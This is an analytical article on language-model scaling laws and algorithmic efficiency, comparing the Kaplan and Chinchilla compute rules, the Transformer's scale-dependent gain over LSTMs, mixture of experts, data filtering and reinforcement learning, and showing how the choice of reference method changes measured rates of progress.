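Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. In their fits, the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute and the best amount of data as the 0.27 power. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful set-up. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, they found that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the training tokens. Their model Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four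 times as large and had used the same compute and a quarter as much data.

Much of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because this made their trends cleaner. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, this omits 93.5% of a model with 5 million parameters but only 8% of one with 900 million. Between those two models, the true size grows by a factor of 174 and the counted size by a factor of about 2,500. Using the counted size therefore makes the best model size appear to rise with compute much faster than it does. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the embedding table with small two-layer Transformers.

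The mistake wastes a larger share of compute as scale grows because it makes the parameter and data terms in Hoffmann and colleagues' equation shrink at different rates. If a developer follows Hoffmann and colleagues, both terms shrink as C^(−0.154). Under the Kaplan rule, the parameter term shrinks as C^(−0.248) but the data term only as C^(−0.076). Once the parameter term is small, nearly all of the remaining reducible loss comes from the shortage of data, but the developer is still spending most of the extra compute on making the model larger.

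Gundlach and colleagues' formulas give the following values:

| Training compute | Loss from model size, Kaplan rule | Loss from data, Kaplan rule | Reducible loss, Kaplan rule | Reducible loss, Chinchilla rule | Gain from switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 18× |

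The two rules divide compute almost identically at about 10^19 FLOP. Below that, the Kaplan rule gives models that are too small rather than too large. In very large runs, the gain from switching away from the Kaplan rule grows roughly as the square root of compute.

This calculation is for models that follow the Kaplan rule exactly, which developers did not quite do. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 used about 1.7 training tokens per parameter and PaLM about 1.4, and consider this close to the Kaplan recommendation. But for GPT-3's compute, about 3×10^23 FLOP, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives roughly 500 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Putting GPT-3's actual size and data into Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gives a potential gain of about 3×, compared with 11× under the exact rule. This may be part of why Ho and colleagues found a gain of only 4× at PaLM's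 scale, where Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about 26×. The direction is the same in both calculations, but figures for the largest runs probably overstate what developers gained in practice.

### Where the gains up to 2023 came from

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3×10^22 FLOP as the training compute for 2023 and extend their lines to that point. Because efficiency gains multiply, they measure each change's share on a logarithmic scale.

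| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The scale-dependent changes in the first two rows together account for a gain of about 1,300×, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1× a year since 2012, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8×.

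These figures come from the current revision of the paper, but most summaries quote the first version, which put the gain for 2023 at 6,930×. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives that figure. The first version also gave a gain of more than 20,000× for compute of around 10^23 FLOP, which it treated as the frontier of 2025. Both Epoch AI and Forethought repeat that number.

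The 88% includes the whole gain from the Transformer, which was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, so it is not the share of progress that would have vanished if training runs had never grown. In Forethought's summary of the first version, the gain up to 2025 was 21,400× with growing compute, but would have been 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. On this account, most of the gain at fixed compute also comes from the Transformer.

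For very small models, trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20× from better algorithms over the decade. That is less than the 32× they estimate for hardware over ten years, based on Moore's law. This differs from the usual account, in which algorithms improve faster than hardware.

### How far the lines can be trusted

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found the argument plausible but objected that it involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The Transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. Ho pointed out that scale-dependence might itself depend on scale, so a difference in slope between tiny models may not persist in large ones. Ho also did not want to rely too heavily on a single paper, and understood from Gundlach that the team had little compute.

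At a gain of 1,300×, an LSTM would need about 1.7×10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOP. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments, and nobody has tested whether the LSTM's scaling trend holds that far. The true gain is larger than 3,360× if the LSTM's improvement slows at larger scales, and smaller if it speeds up once the network is big enough to be useful.

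There is some reason to worry about the second case, because most of the parameters in even the largest LSTM are in its embedding table. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the model stores 384 numbers for each, so the table holds about 19 million of the 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent part, which distinguishes an LSTM from a Transformer, has little more than a million. Gundlach and colleagues avoided Kaplan and colleagues' counting error by measuring the FLOP of the whole network. But the Kaplan rule is an example of how a clean trend in small models, where the embedding table dominates, can give the wrong slope for large ones.

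The revision includes a sensitivity analysis in which Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, or only about 0.0065. If they hold the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and pivot the line around that point, the total for 2023 ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If they instead hold the coefficient A fixed, which pivots the line at 1 FLOP, the total ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×.

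The first range is more informative, because pivoting at 1 FLOP also shifts the line away from the measured losses, so the extremes of the second range describe an LSTM that contradicts the experiments. The first range is still wide, with a factor of 74 between its ends. In every variant, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress, so the finding that scale matters is more robust than any particular total. When Gundlach and colleagues tried values from 1.6 to 2.2 for the assumed floor E, the total changed far less than it did when they varied the exponents.

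Whether 25% is a reasonable amount to vary the gap by depends on how large the errors in the exponents could be. The statistical error in the LSTM's exponent is only about 0.001, which by itself would move the total by roughly a third. Poor tuning is the larger danger. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* warns that a recipe whose settings do not change correctly with model size produces a worse scaling law, and its experiments use a separately fitted recipe for each architecture. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the learning rate, but kept the batch size and most other settings the same at every size.

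They acknowledge that tuning the LSTM thoroughly at each scale might improve its slope. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Their trouble with plain gradient descent shows how much a single setting can matter. They found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer with plain gradient descent at batch sizes above 128, but with small batches and high momentum the slope was almost the same as AdamW's. Better tuning of the LSTM would most likely shrink the Transformer's advantage and probably lower the 3,360× figure.

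The experiments' biggest omission is the effect of changes in training data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, partly because losses on different texts are hard to compare. The studies they consulted suggest that most historical web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though the claimed gain for one newer dataset, DCLM, is 10×. Better data might also change the slope, which the experiments cannot detect. The experiments also leave out everything after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models.

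Data could also help close the remaining 6.5× gap between 3,360× and Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. But closing it would not prove much, because the 22,000× is itself rough and the uncertainty range for 3,360× is so wide that the two could agree by luck.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless credits Gundlach and colleagues with showing "conclusively" that the usual model, which applies one multiplier at every scale, is wrong. That seems fair for the step from this LSTM to the Transformer, in the range where they trained both. The paper then gives another reason why past progress favoured large runs: researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they developed algorithms that work well at large scale. Had they expected compute to stay fixed, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. If so, the slow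 progress at small scale since 2012 partly reflects what researchers chose to work on, and is weaker evidence of what they could have found.

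## Which other improvements grow or shrink with scale?

Gundlach and colleagues did not test three important kinds of improvement: mixture-of-experts designs, better training data and reinforcement learning. Mixture-of-experts designs appear to save more compute as training runs grow, while strict filtering of web text appears to save less. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

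### Improvements that pay off in large models

Sanderson and colleagues sorted seven improvements to language models by whether their benefits appear at every scale or mainly at large ones. They used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each improvement.

| Improvement | What it does | Published gain | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Connects each token directly to earlier ones | 20× to 50× | Dependent |
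| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7× to 11× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Connects each token to only some earlier ones | 4.8× to 7× | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less data about earlier tokens | 1× | Dependent |
| Rotary encoding | Marks the position of tokens | 1.7× | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside the network | 1.67× | Independent |
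| FlashAttention | Moves less data around the chip's memory | 1× | Independent |

Most of these gains were each estimated from a single comparison, which isn't enough to tell whether the gain changes with scale. The figure for layer normalisation comes from a 2016 LSTM that needed about 40% fewer training steps with it. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 million) and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (30.8 million), but the two models also differ in their chips and in many other parts of their design.

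Sanderson and colleagues therefore had to classify most improvements by argument. This can stretch the meaning of "compute-dependent", as it does with multi-query attention. A Transformer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, and each head normally stores its own data about every earlier token. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, training took almost exactly as long per token as with ordinary attention, and the model's predictions were slightly worse. But the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, because the chip had much less stored data to read.

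This saving matters more for large models and long texts, where memory is often the bottleneck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists multi-query attention among the changes that made long contexts practical, and notes that later variants recovered most of the lost quality. The method therefore becomes more useful with scale, even if its gain in training compute stays at about 1×. Layer normalisation, by contrast, speeds up training itself, and did so in the small networks of 2016.

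Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, summarizes their results in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances, but the share depends on how one counts. Multiplying the published gains gives roughly 670× to 3,850× for the compute-dependent group and 2.8× for the independent group, so the dependent group's share is 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, but the match is partly a coincidence, since they counted mixture of experts as scale-invariant.

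### A test at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues also tested five of the improvements on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The compact version had about 50 million parameters and the full version about 110 million. They trained each for 50,000 steps, though the full version would need about 600,000 to converge. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final loss by the number the altered model took to reach the same loss. If the altered model never reached that loss, they used the altered model's best loss instead.

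| Change to the plain model | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query and sparse attention harmed the compact model and were nearly neutral in the full one, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their classification. But the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent improvements also changed, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the gain would vanish at around 220 million parameters. That is hard to believe, because developers of far larger models still use rotary encoding and close relatives of layer normalisation. The drop is more likely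 due to short training runs.

FlashAttention gives a rough estimate of the noise. It performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so it should leave the loss unchanged, but the measured losses differed by 0.005 in the compact model and 0.010 in the full one. Multi-query attention beat the plain full model by 0.007, which is less than the 0.010 difference with FlashAttention.

The reported gain of 0.96× for sparse attention in the full model also looks wrong. That model reached a loss of 3.418, well below the plain model's 3.542, so it must have matched the plain model's loss before the end of training. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, that means a gain above 1×. Correcting this would strengthen the case that sparse attention improves with scale, but two sizes this close together are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

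FlashAttention showed the clearest growth with scale. It cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the compact model, a 1.28× speed-up, and from 484 to 320 for the full one, a 1.51× speed-up. This saving doesn't appear in FLOP counts. A developer can use it to run more operations on the same chips in the same time, but a forecaster who includes those extra operations in training compute would double-count the gain by also including it in algorithmic progress.

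### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these layers with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can store many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, count toward training compute.

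Forethought objected to Gundlach and colleagues' constant gain of 2× because two scaling studies found larger gains that grow with compute. The two studies differ on how large the gains are.

For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data change with compute, separately for mixture-of-experts and ordinary (dense) models. They then varied the design of the experts in runs of about 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP and measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss.

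Activating a smaller share of the experts and using more compute raised the gain most. For a design that activates about 3% of its experts and uses the best expert size, the paper's formula implies that the gain rises by about 26% with every tenfold increase in compute, or roughly as compute to the power of 0.1. This is far slower than the growth of the LSTM-to-Transformer gain, but it compounds over many orders of magnitude.

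*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) reports over 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters. It mainly studies granularity, or how finely the experts are split. Smaller experts let the router send each token to a more precise combination of them. From the fitted curves, the paper estimates a compute gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP.

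| Compute of the mixture-of-experts run | Constant gain in Gundlach and colleagues | Tian and colleagues' formula | Krajewski and colleagues' curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 FLOP | 2× | 2.9× | |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2× | 4.6× | 20× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2× | 7.2× | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2× | 14× | 40× |

Tian and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, defined granularity differently, and trained with uniform settings instead of tuning them for each level of compute. The first two cannot explain much if Tian and colleagues' own formula is right. Activating one expert in 64 instead of one in 32 would raise the gain at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.6× to about 5.5×, and 4.6× is already the gain at the best granularity. The training settings are therefore the most likely explanation, because poorly tuned dense models would exaggerate the gain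 from experts.

Extrapolation is another possible reason. Krajewski and colleagues' largest mixture-of-experts runs used less than 10^20 FLOP, so the 40× figure requires extrapolating their results by more than five orders of magnitude in compute. Their fits imply that loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.065 for mixture-of-experts models and −0.063 for dense ones. These exponents are so close that a small error in either one could considerably change how fast the gain grows with compute.

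Tian and colleagues checked their prediction on a larger pair of models: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times the compute. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, that difference corresponds to roughly a fifth of the compute at this scale, so the compute gain was close to 7× whichever model had the lower loss. The mixture-of-experts model averaged slightly higher on a set of tests (45.5 against 44.0) but scored much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems (35.7 against 48.0).

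This check and the more careful tuning make Tian and colleagues' figures the better guide. But the pair is only one comparison, at around 10^22 FLOP, so it cannot confirm the slope by itself.

In 2022, Clark and colleagues had found instead that the advantage of mixture of experts shrinks as models grow, and that dense models eventually perform better. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Both later teams argue that this undertrained the large mixture-of-experts models, which do best with fewer active parameters and more data than dense ones. The advantage grows when developers increase the data along with the model. Theory allows either pattern. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents.

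A constant 2× therefore looks too low for large runs. Replacing it with Tian and colleagues' formula, applied at the 2023 compute level, would raise Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain since 2012 from 3,360× to about 12,000×. However, much of that increase would belong to the years after 2023, because researchers only published the fine-grained designs behind it in 2024.

FLOP counts also leave out the extra memory and communication that this gain requires. The larger model in Tian and colleagues' test does about a seventh of the arithmetic of the dense model it was compared with, but a developer has to store nearly three times as many parameters and move data between experts on different chips. Developers with large, well-connected clusters can do this more easily, which is one reason Sanderson and colleagues call the method compute-dependent.

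### Better data in small models

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separated improvements in data from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public training dataset. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger crawl.

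The researchers compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0× gain over the oldest (1.51× a year), and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7× gain (1.24× a year).

Upgrading the data and the model together gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the effects on scores can add even when the compute-equivalent gains do not multiply, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for the parts of the Transformer.

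The tests also affect which data looks best. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Much of that material probably does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English, but the Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

Other evidence suggests that data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better. Developers now pay experts to write problems and worked answers, and use AI models to generate more. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about a 600th of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks this saving down into 8× from better data,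 5× from better learning algorithms, 6× from cheaper hardware and 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the one for data is not far from the 12× in the experiment.

Much of this newer data closely resembles the tasks in the tests. Training on it can be a real improvement, since users also want models that are good at mathematics and programming, but the gain is specific to those tasks. A model that has seen thousands of worked mathematics problems may need far less compute to pass a mathematics test while being no better at predicting ordinary web text.

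### Whether data gains last in larger runs

The researchers warned that the 2026 experiment's result may not hold at the frontier. Small models can store little, so poor text crowds out useful text, while large models have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run may have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.

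Model improvements may also matter more in large runs than the experiment suggests. Many prevent failures that are rare in small runs, such as unstable training or running out of memory on long texts. They save little compute in a small test, but a large run may be impossible without them.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) directly tested the argument about filtering. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, and measured how well the models predicted three cleaner collections of text.

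Unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. With a 15-million-parameter model, most of the filtered versions stayed ahead of it however long training lasted, but with models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately mixed in junk data, made by putting the words of web pages in random order. This made small models worse, but given enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than with the original text alone. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can learn this without getting worse at normal word order. They illustrate the idea with a simple linear model, which can learn each type of data separately if it has enough capacity. If it has too little, the types interfere with one another.

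A filter's compute-equivalent gain over unfiltered text starts above 1× and eventually falls below it, though the turning point may be very far away. Larger collections need much more training before unfiltered text gives better results. To reach that point, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion.

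Extending this pattern to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl gives a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite. Two ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. But both extrapolate over a 24,000-fold increase in the collection's size and compare raw text with only one filtered dataset, a reconstruction of RefinedWeb.

A simple calculation also suggests that filtering will remain useful for some time. That filter keeps 13% of the full collection, or about 31 trillion tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run would need about 3×10^26 FLOP to use all of that text once. Developers can also repeat text about four times before the benefit drops much, according to earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite. But many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which would exhaust the text with less compute.

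The 12× gain need not shrink, however. The 2019 collection in that experiment, OpenWebText, was itself selective and had only about 9 billion tokens, so a compute-optimal run of 10^24 FLOP would have to repeat it about 200 times. A large modern collection could therefore have a bigger advantage over it at that scale than at 10^19 FLOP, even if the modern collection's filters had become less useful. Better selection might also help large runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, which found that loss can fall faster than a power law with the right method of pruning data. "Better data" combines improvements that scale in different ways, and nobody has repeated the 2019–2025 comparison with large models.

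### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model writes out its working on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that moving from conventional to reasoning models gave about the same gain as using ten times as much pre-training compute. Reasoning models cost considerably more to run because they generate much more text per answer.

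This gain should depend on scale, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a 0.1% chance, the model has a 94% chance of failing every time and learning nothing from that problem. More pre-training raises the chance of success, so the model can learn from harder problems. Forethought adds that small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It considers the method rather likely to be strongly scale-dependent, though it acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

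The threshold depends on training data as well as compute. Better pre-training data or easier starting problems can raise a small model's success rate, so a small model that fails with one dataset might learn well with another.

Researchers have measured the Transformer's gain as a function of compute, but doing the same for reinforcement learning is difficult. Reinforcement learning comes last, after choices about data, pre-training and an intermediate stage of training, and any of these can change how well it works. An experimenter would have to vary the compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, and also decide how long the model may reason before answering. The gain would then be a function of at least three compute variables instead of a single curve.

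It is also unclear what to measure. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning matters mostly because models can apply what they learn to unfamiliar tasks, and knows of no agreed way to measure that. Loss on ordinary text would miss most of the benefit. On hard problems, the older method may not match the new one at any level of compute, which would leave the compute-equivalent gain undefined. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning and long reasoning among the changes that efficiency figures cannot really capture.

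Ho and Berg's 10× is therefore best read as an estimate for particular models and tests. The little evidence available suggests the gain probably grows with scale.

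## Why can the same models show fast progress or none?

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method the new models are compared with. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger language models gains about 63% a year in efficiency over the LSTM, but nothing over an ordinary dense Transformer. Both figures can be right because the LSTM and the Transformer have scaling lines with different slopes.

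### From two slopes to effective compute

After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues fitted one power law to their small LSTM runs and another to their Modern Transformer runs. With C for the LSTM's compute and K for the Transformer's, the laws are:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·K^(−0.093)

The formulas below are arithmetic from these two fits, not results from the paper. Setting the two losses equal and solving for K gives

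K ≈ 4,200·C^0.72

The exponent is 0.067/0.093, and the constant is (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.093). The compute-equivalent gain is C/K, so

f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

The gain is about 7 when the LSTM uses 10^16 FLOP and 340 when it uses 10^22. It falls to 1 at about 10^13 FLOP, where the lines cross.

Forecasters usually know the compute of the new model and want to know what it is worth in terms of the old method. Solving for C instead gives

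C ≈ K^1.39 / 106,000

The exponent is now 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. If a developer trains a Transformer with ten times as much compute, the model's LSTM-equivalent compute rises by a factor of 10^1.39, or about 24. A factor of 10 comes from the larger run, and the remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the widening gap between the lines.

| Compute | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the Transformer uses this much | LSTM-equivalent compute of that Transformer |
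| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 FLOP | 7× | 15× | 1.5×10^17 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26× | 91× | 9.1×10^19 FLOP |
| 10^20 FLOP | 93× | 540× | 5.4×10^22 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340× | 3,200× | 3.2×10^25 FLOP |

The two gain columns are easy to confuse. Sanderson and colleagues, for instance, estimated that the Transformer gave a gain of 20× to 50×, which Gundlach and colleagues take to apply at around 10^19 FLOP. The fits give a gain of 49× if 10^19 FLOP is the LSTM's compute, but about 220× if it is the Transformer's.

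The 3,200× gain in the bottom row is also larger than the 1,300× in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown of progress up to 2023. That breakdown starts from the Retro Transformer, whose line is slightly shallower, and treats later changes to its components as a constant gain.

The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so small errors in the exponents change the results substantially. Rounding the exponents to three decimal places changes the 3,200× figure by a factor of about two. If the LSTM's exponent were off by 0.0065, the amount used in Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, ten times the compute would count as 18 or 34 times, depending on the direction of the error, instead of 24.

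### One series of models, several rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, all of the same design but trained with exponentially increasing compute. Each model is more efficient relative to the LSTM than the one before. At the historical growth rate of training compute, the efficiency gain over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year. The rounded fits above give 73% if compute grows 4.1× a year.

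Relative to a dense Transformer, the gain stays at 2×, so its growth rate is zero. This assumes that mixture of experts saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the saving instead grows with scale as Tian and colleagues' formula implies, the growth rate is about 15% a year.

If the sides of a square double in length every year, its area quadruples every year, and both rates describe the same growth. LSTM-equivalent and Transformer-equivalent compute are related in a similar way, because one is proportional to a power of the other. If the two lines were parallel, converting between them would only take a constant factor, like converting miles to kilometres, and the growth rates would agree.

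The growth rate can also change over time with a fixed reference. Gundlach and colleagues show this by comparing dense Transformers trained under the Chinchilla rule with reference Transformers trained under the Kaplan rule. Their formulas imply a gain of about 1.3× for a Chinchilla-rule run of 10^20 FLOP, 6× for one of 10^22 and 170× for one of 10^24. With compute growing 4.1× a year, the gain would rise by roughly 60% a year over the first hundredfold increase in compute and 175% a year over the second. A forecaster who saw only these gains might conclude that research was accelerating, even though the only discovery was a correction to how developers divide their compute.

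The rate would be undefined if LSTMs stopped improving at some loss and a Transformer reached a lower one, because no amount of LSTM compute would match the Transformer.

### Why an old rate can mislead a forecast

A forecaster can use either reference without harm, as long as they use it consistently. Suppose a developer keeps the Modern Transformer's design unchanged and increases training compute by 4.1× a year for five years, or about 1,160× in total. LSTM-equivalent compute then rises about 17,900×. To predict the loss, the forecaster has to put one of these numbers into a scaling law.

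| Measure of growth | Total growth | Scaling law used | Reducible loss left after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer compute | 1,160× | Transformer | 52% |
| LSTM-equivalent compute | 17,900× | LSTM | 52% |
| LSTM-equivalent compute | 17,900× | Transformer | 40% |

The first two rows agree because they describe the same models. The third row counts the Transformer's advantage twice, because the LSTM-equivalent figure already includes the benefit of the steeper slope and the Transformer's scaling law adds it again. The third row therefore gives the loss of a run about 15 times as large as the real one.

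Forecasters can make the same mistake less obviously. They may multiply a historical rate of efficiency growth by the expected growth in training compute, then judge the result by how much models have improved with compute recently. If some of the historical rate came from the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, that part will not make future Transformers more efficient than today's.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical world in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold as training runs get larger, an analyst could record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though they did not change after the 2018 switch. Over seven years, that is about 39% a year (the post's own figure is 50%).

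The post argues that this explains much of Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. That is plausible but hard to quantify, because their data also include models from different years with similar training compute. In the imaginary world, the later models would be no better than the earlier ones, and a regression with enough such pairs could detect the lack of improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues write that continued growth relative to a fixed old algorithm is "no guarantee of any progress at all" over current models. In their example, the measured rate is still 63% a year even though researchers have stopped improving the algorithm. They distinguish this problem from the familiar warning that researchers may run out of ideas.

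An improvement with the same benefit at every scale multiplies effective compute only once, so sustaining growth of 63% a year would take a new 1.63× improvement every year. The scale-invariant changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted between 2012 and 2023 multiply to 2.6×, or about 9% a year. That total excludes better data, which may add much more, but the architecture and training changes alone fall far short of 63%. Without enough scale-invariant improvements, researchers would have to find another method whose efficiency advantage over today's Transformers grows with scale.

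### Could there be another method like the Transformer?

The best argument for continued fast progress is the precedent of the Transformer, which had a steeper scaling line than the LSTM. If a new method raised the exponent by the same proportion again, from the Transformer's 0.093 to about 0.129, each tenfold increase in compute would equal a 24-fold increase in Transformer compute, or about an 85-fold increase in LSTM compute. With training runs growing 4.1× a year, the new method's efficiency gain would grow 1.7-fold a year relative to the Transformer and 3.7-fold relative to the LSTM. A single discovery could therefore speed up measured progress for years.

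Commenters on the LessWrong post presenting the paper, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, drew opposite conclusions from the small number of such discoveries. One pointed out that if two changes produced 91% of past progress (the figure in the paper's first version), nobody can know what a third might do. Another thought the remaining improvements looked like diminishing returns, so algorithmic research would achieve little unless compute also grew.

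Two events are too few to settle this. If scale-dependent methods arrived at random, at an average rate of two every eleven years, the chance of seeing none in the next five would be 40%. The record may also be weaker than it looks, because one of the two events, the replacement of the Kaplan rule, fixed a mistake that developers can correct only once. If we count only the Transformer, the chance of seeing none in five years rises to 63%.

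The number of past discoveries may also be a poor guide to future ones if, as Forethought suggests, larger runs open up new algorithms and make them easier to spot. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A researcher who then built a very bad one might get only a 100-fold gain over the LSTM, rather than 1,000-fold, but the gain would still be obvious. This example does not show that more such methods exist.

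Anson Ho is more doubtful in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho accepts that some methods might greatly improve models without more training compute, including methods that look unimpressive at small scale. But Ho suspects they are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. This objection is weaker for methods that only become useful in training runs larger than any so far, the kind Forethought has in mind.

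Some evidence suggests that the Transformer was not unique. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of training curves. The advantage of mixture of experts over dense models probably also grows with scale, though it is much smaller than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Sanderson and colleagues say that the compute-dependent advances they studied all directly affect attention, but their list includes mixture of experts, which usually changes the feed-forward layers instead. The pattern is therefore not a reliable guide to where to look for more such advances.

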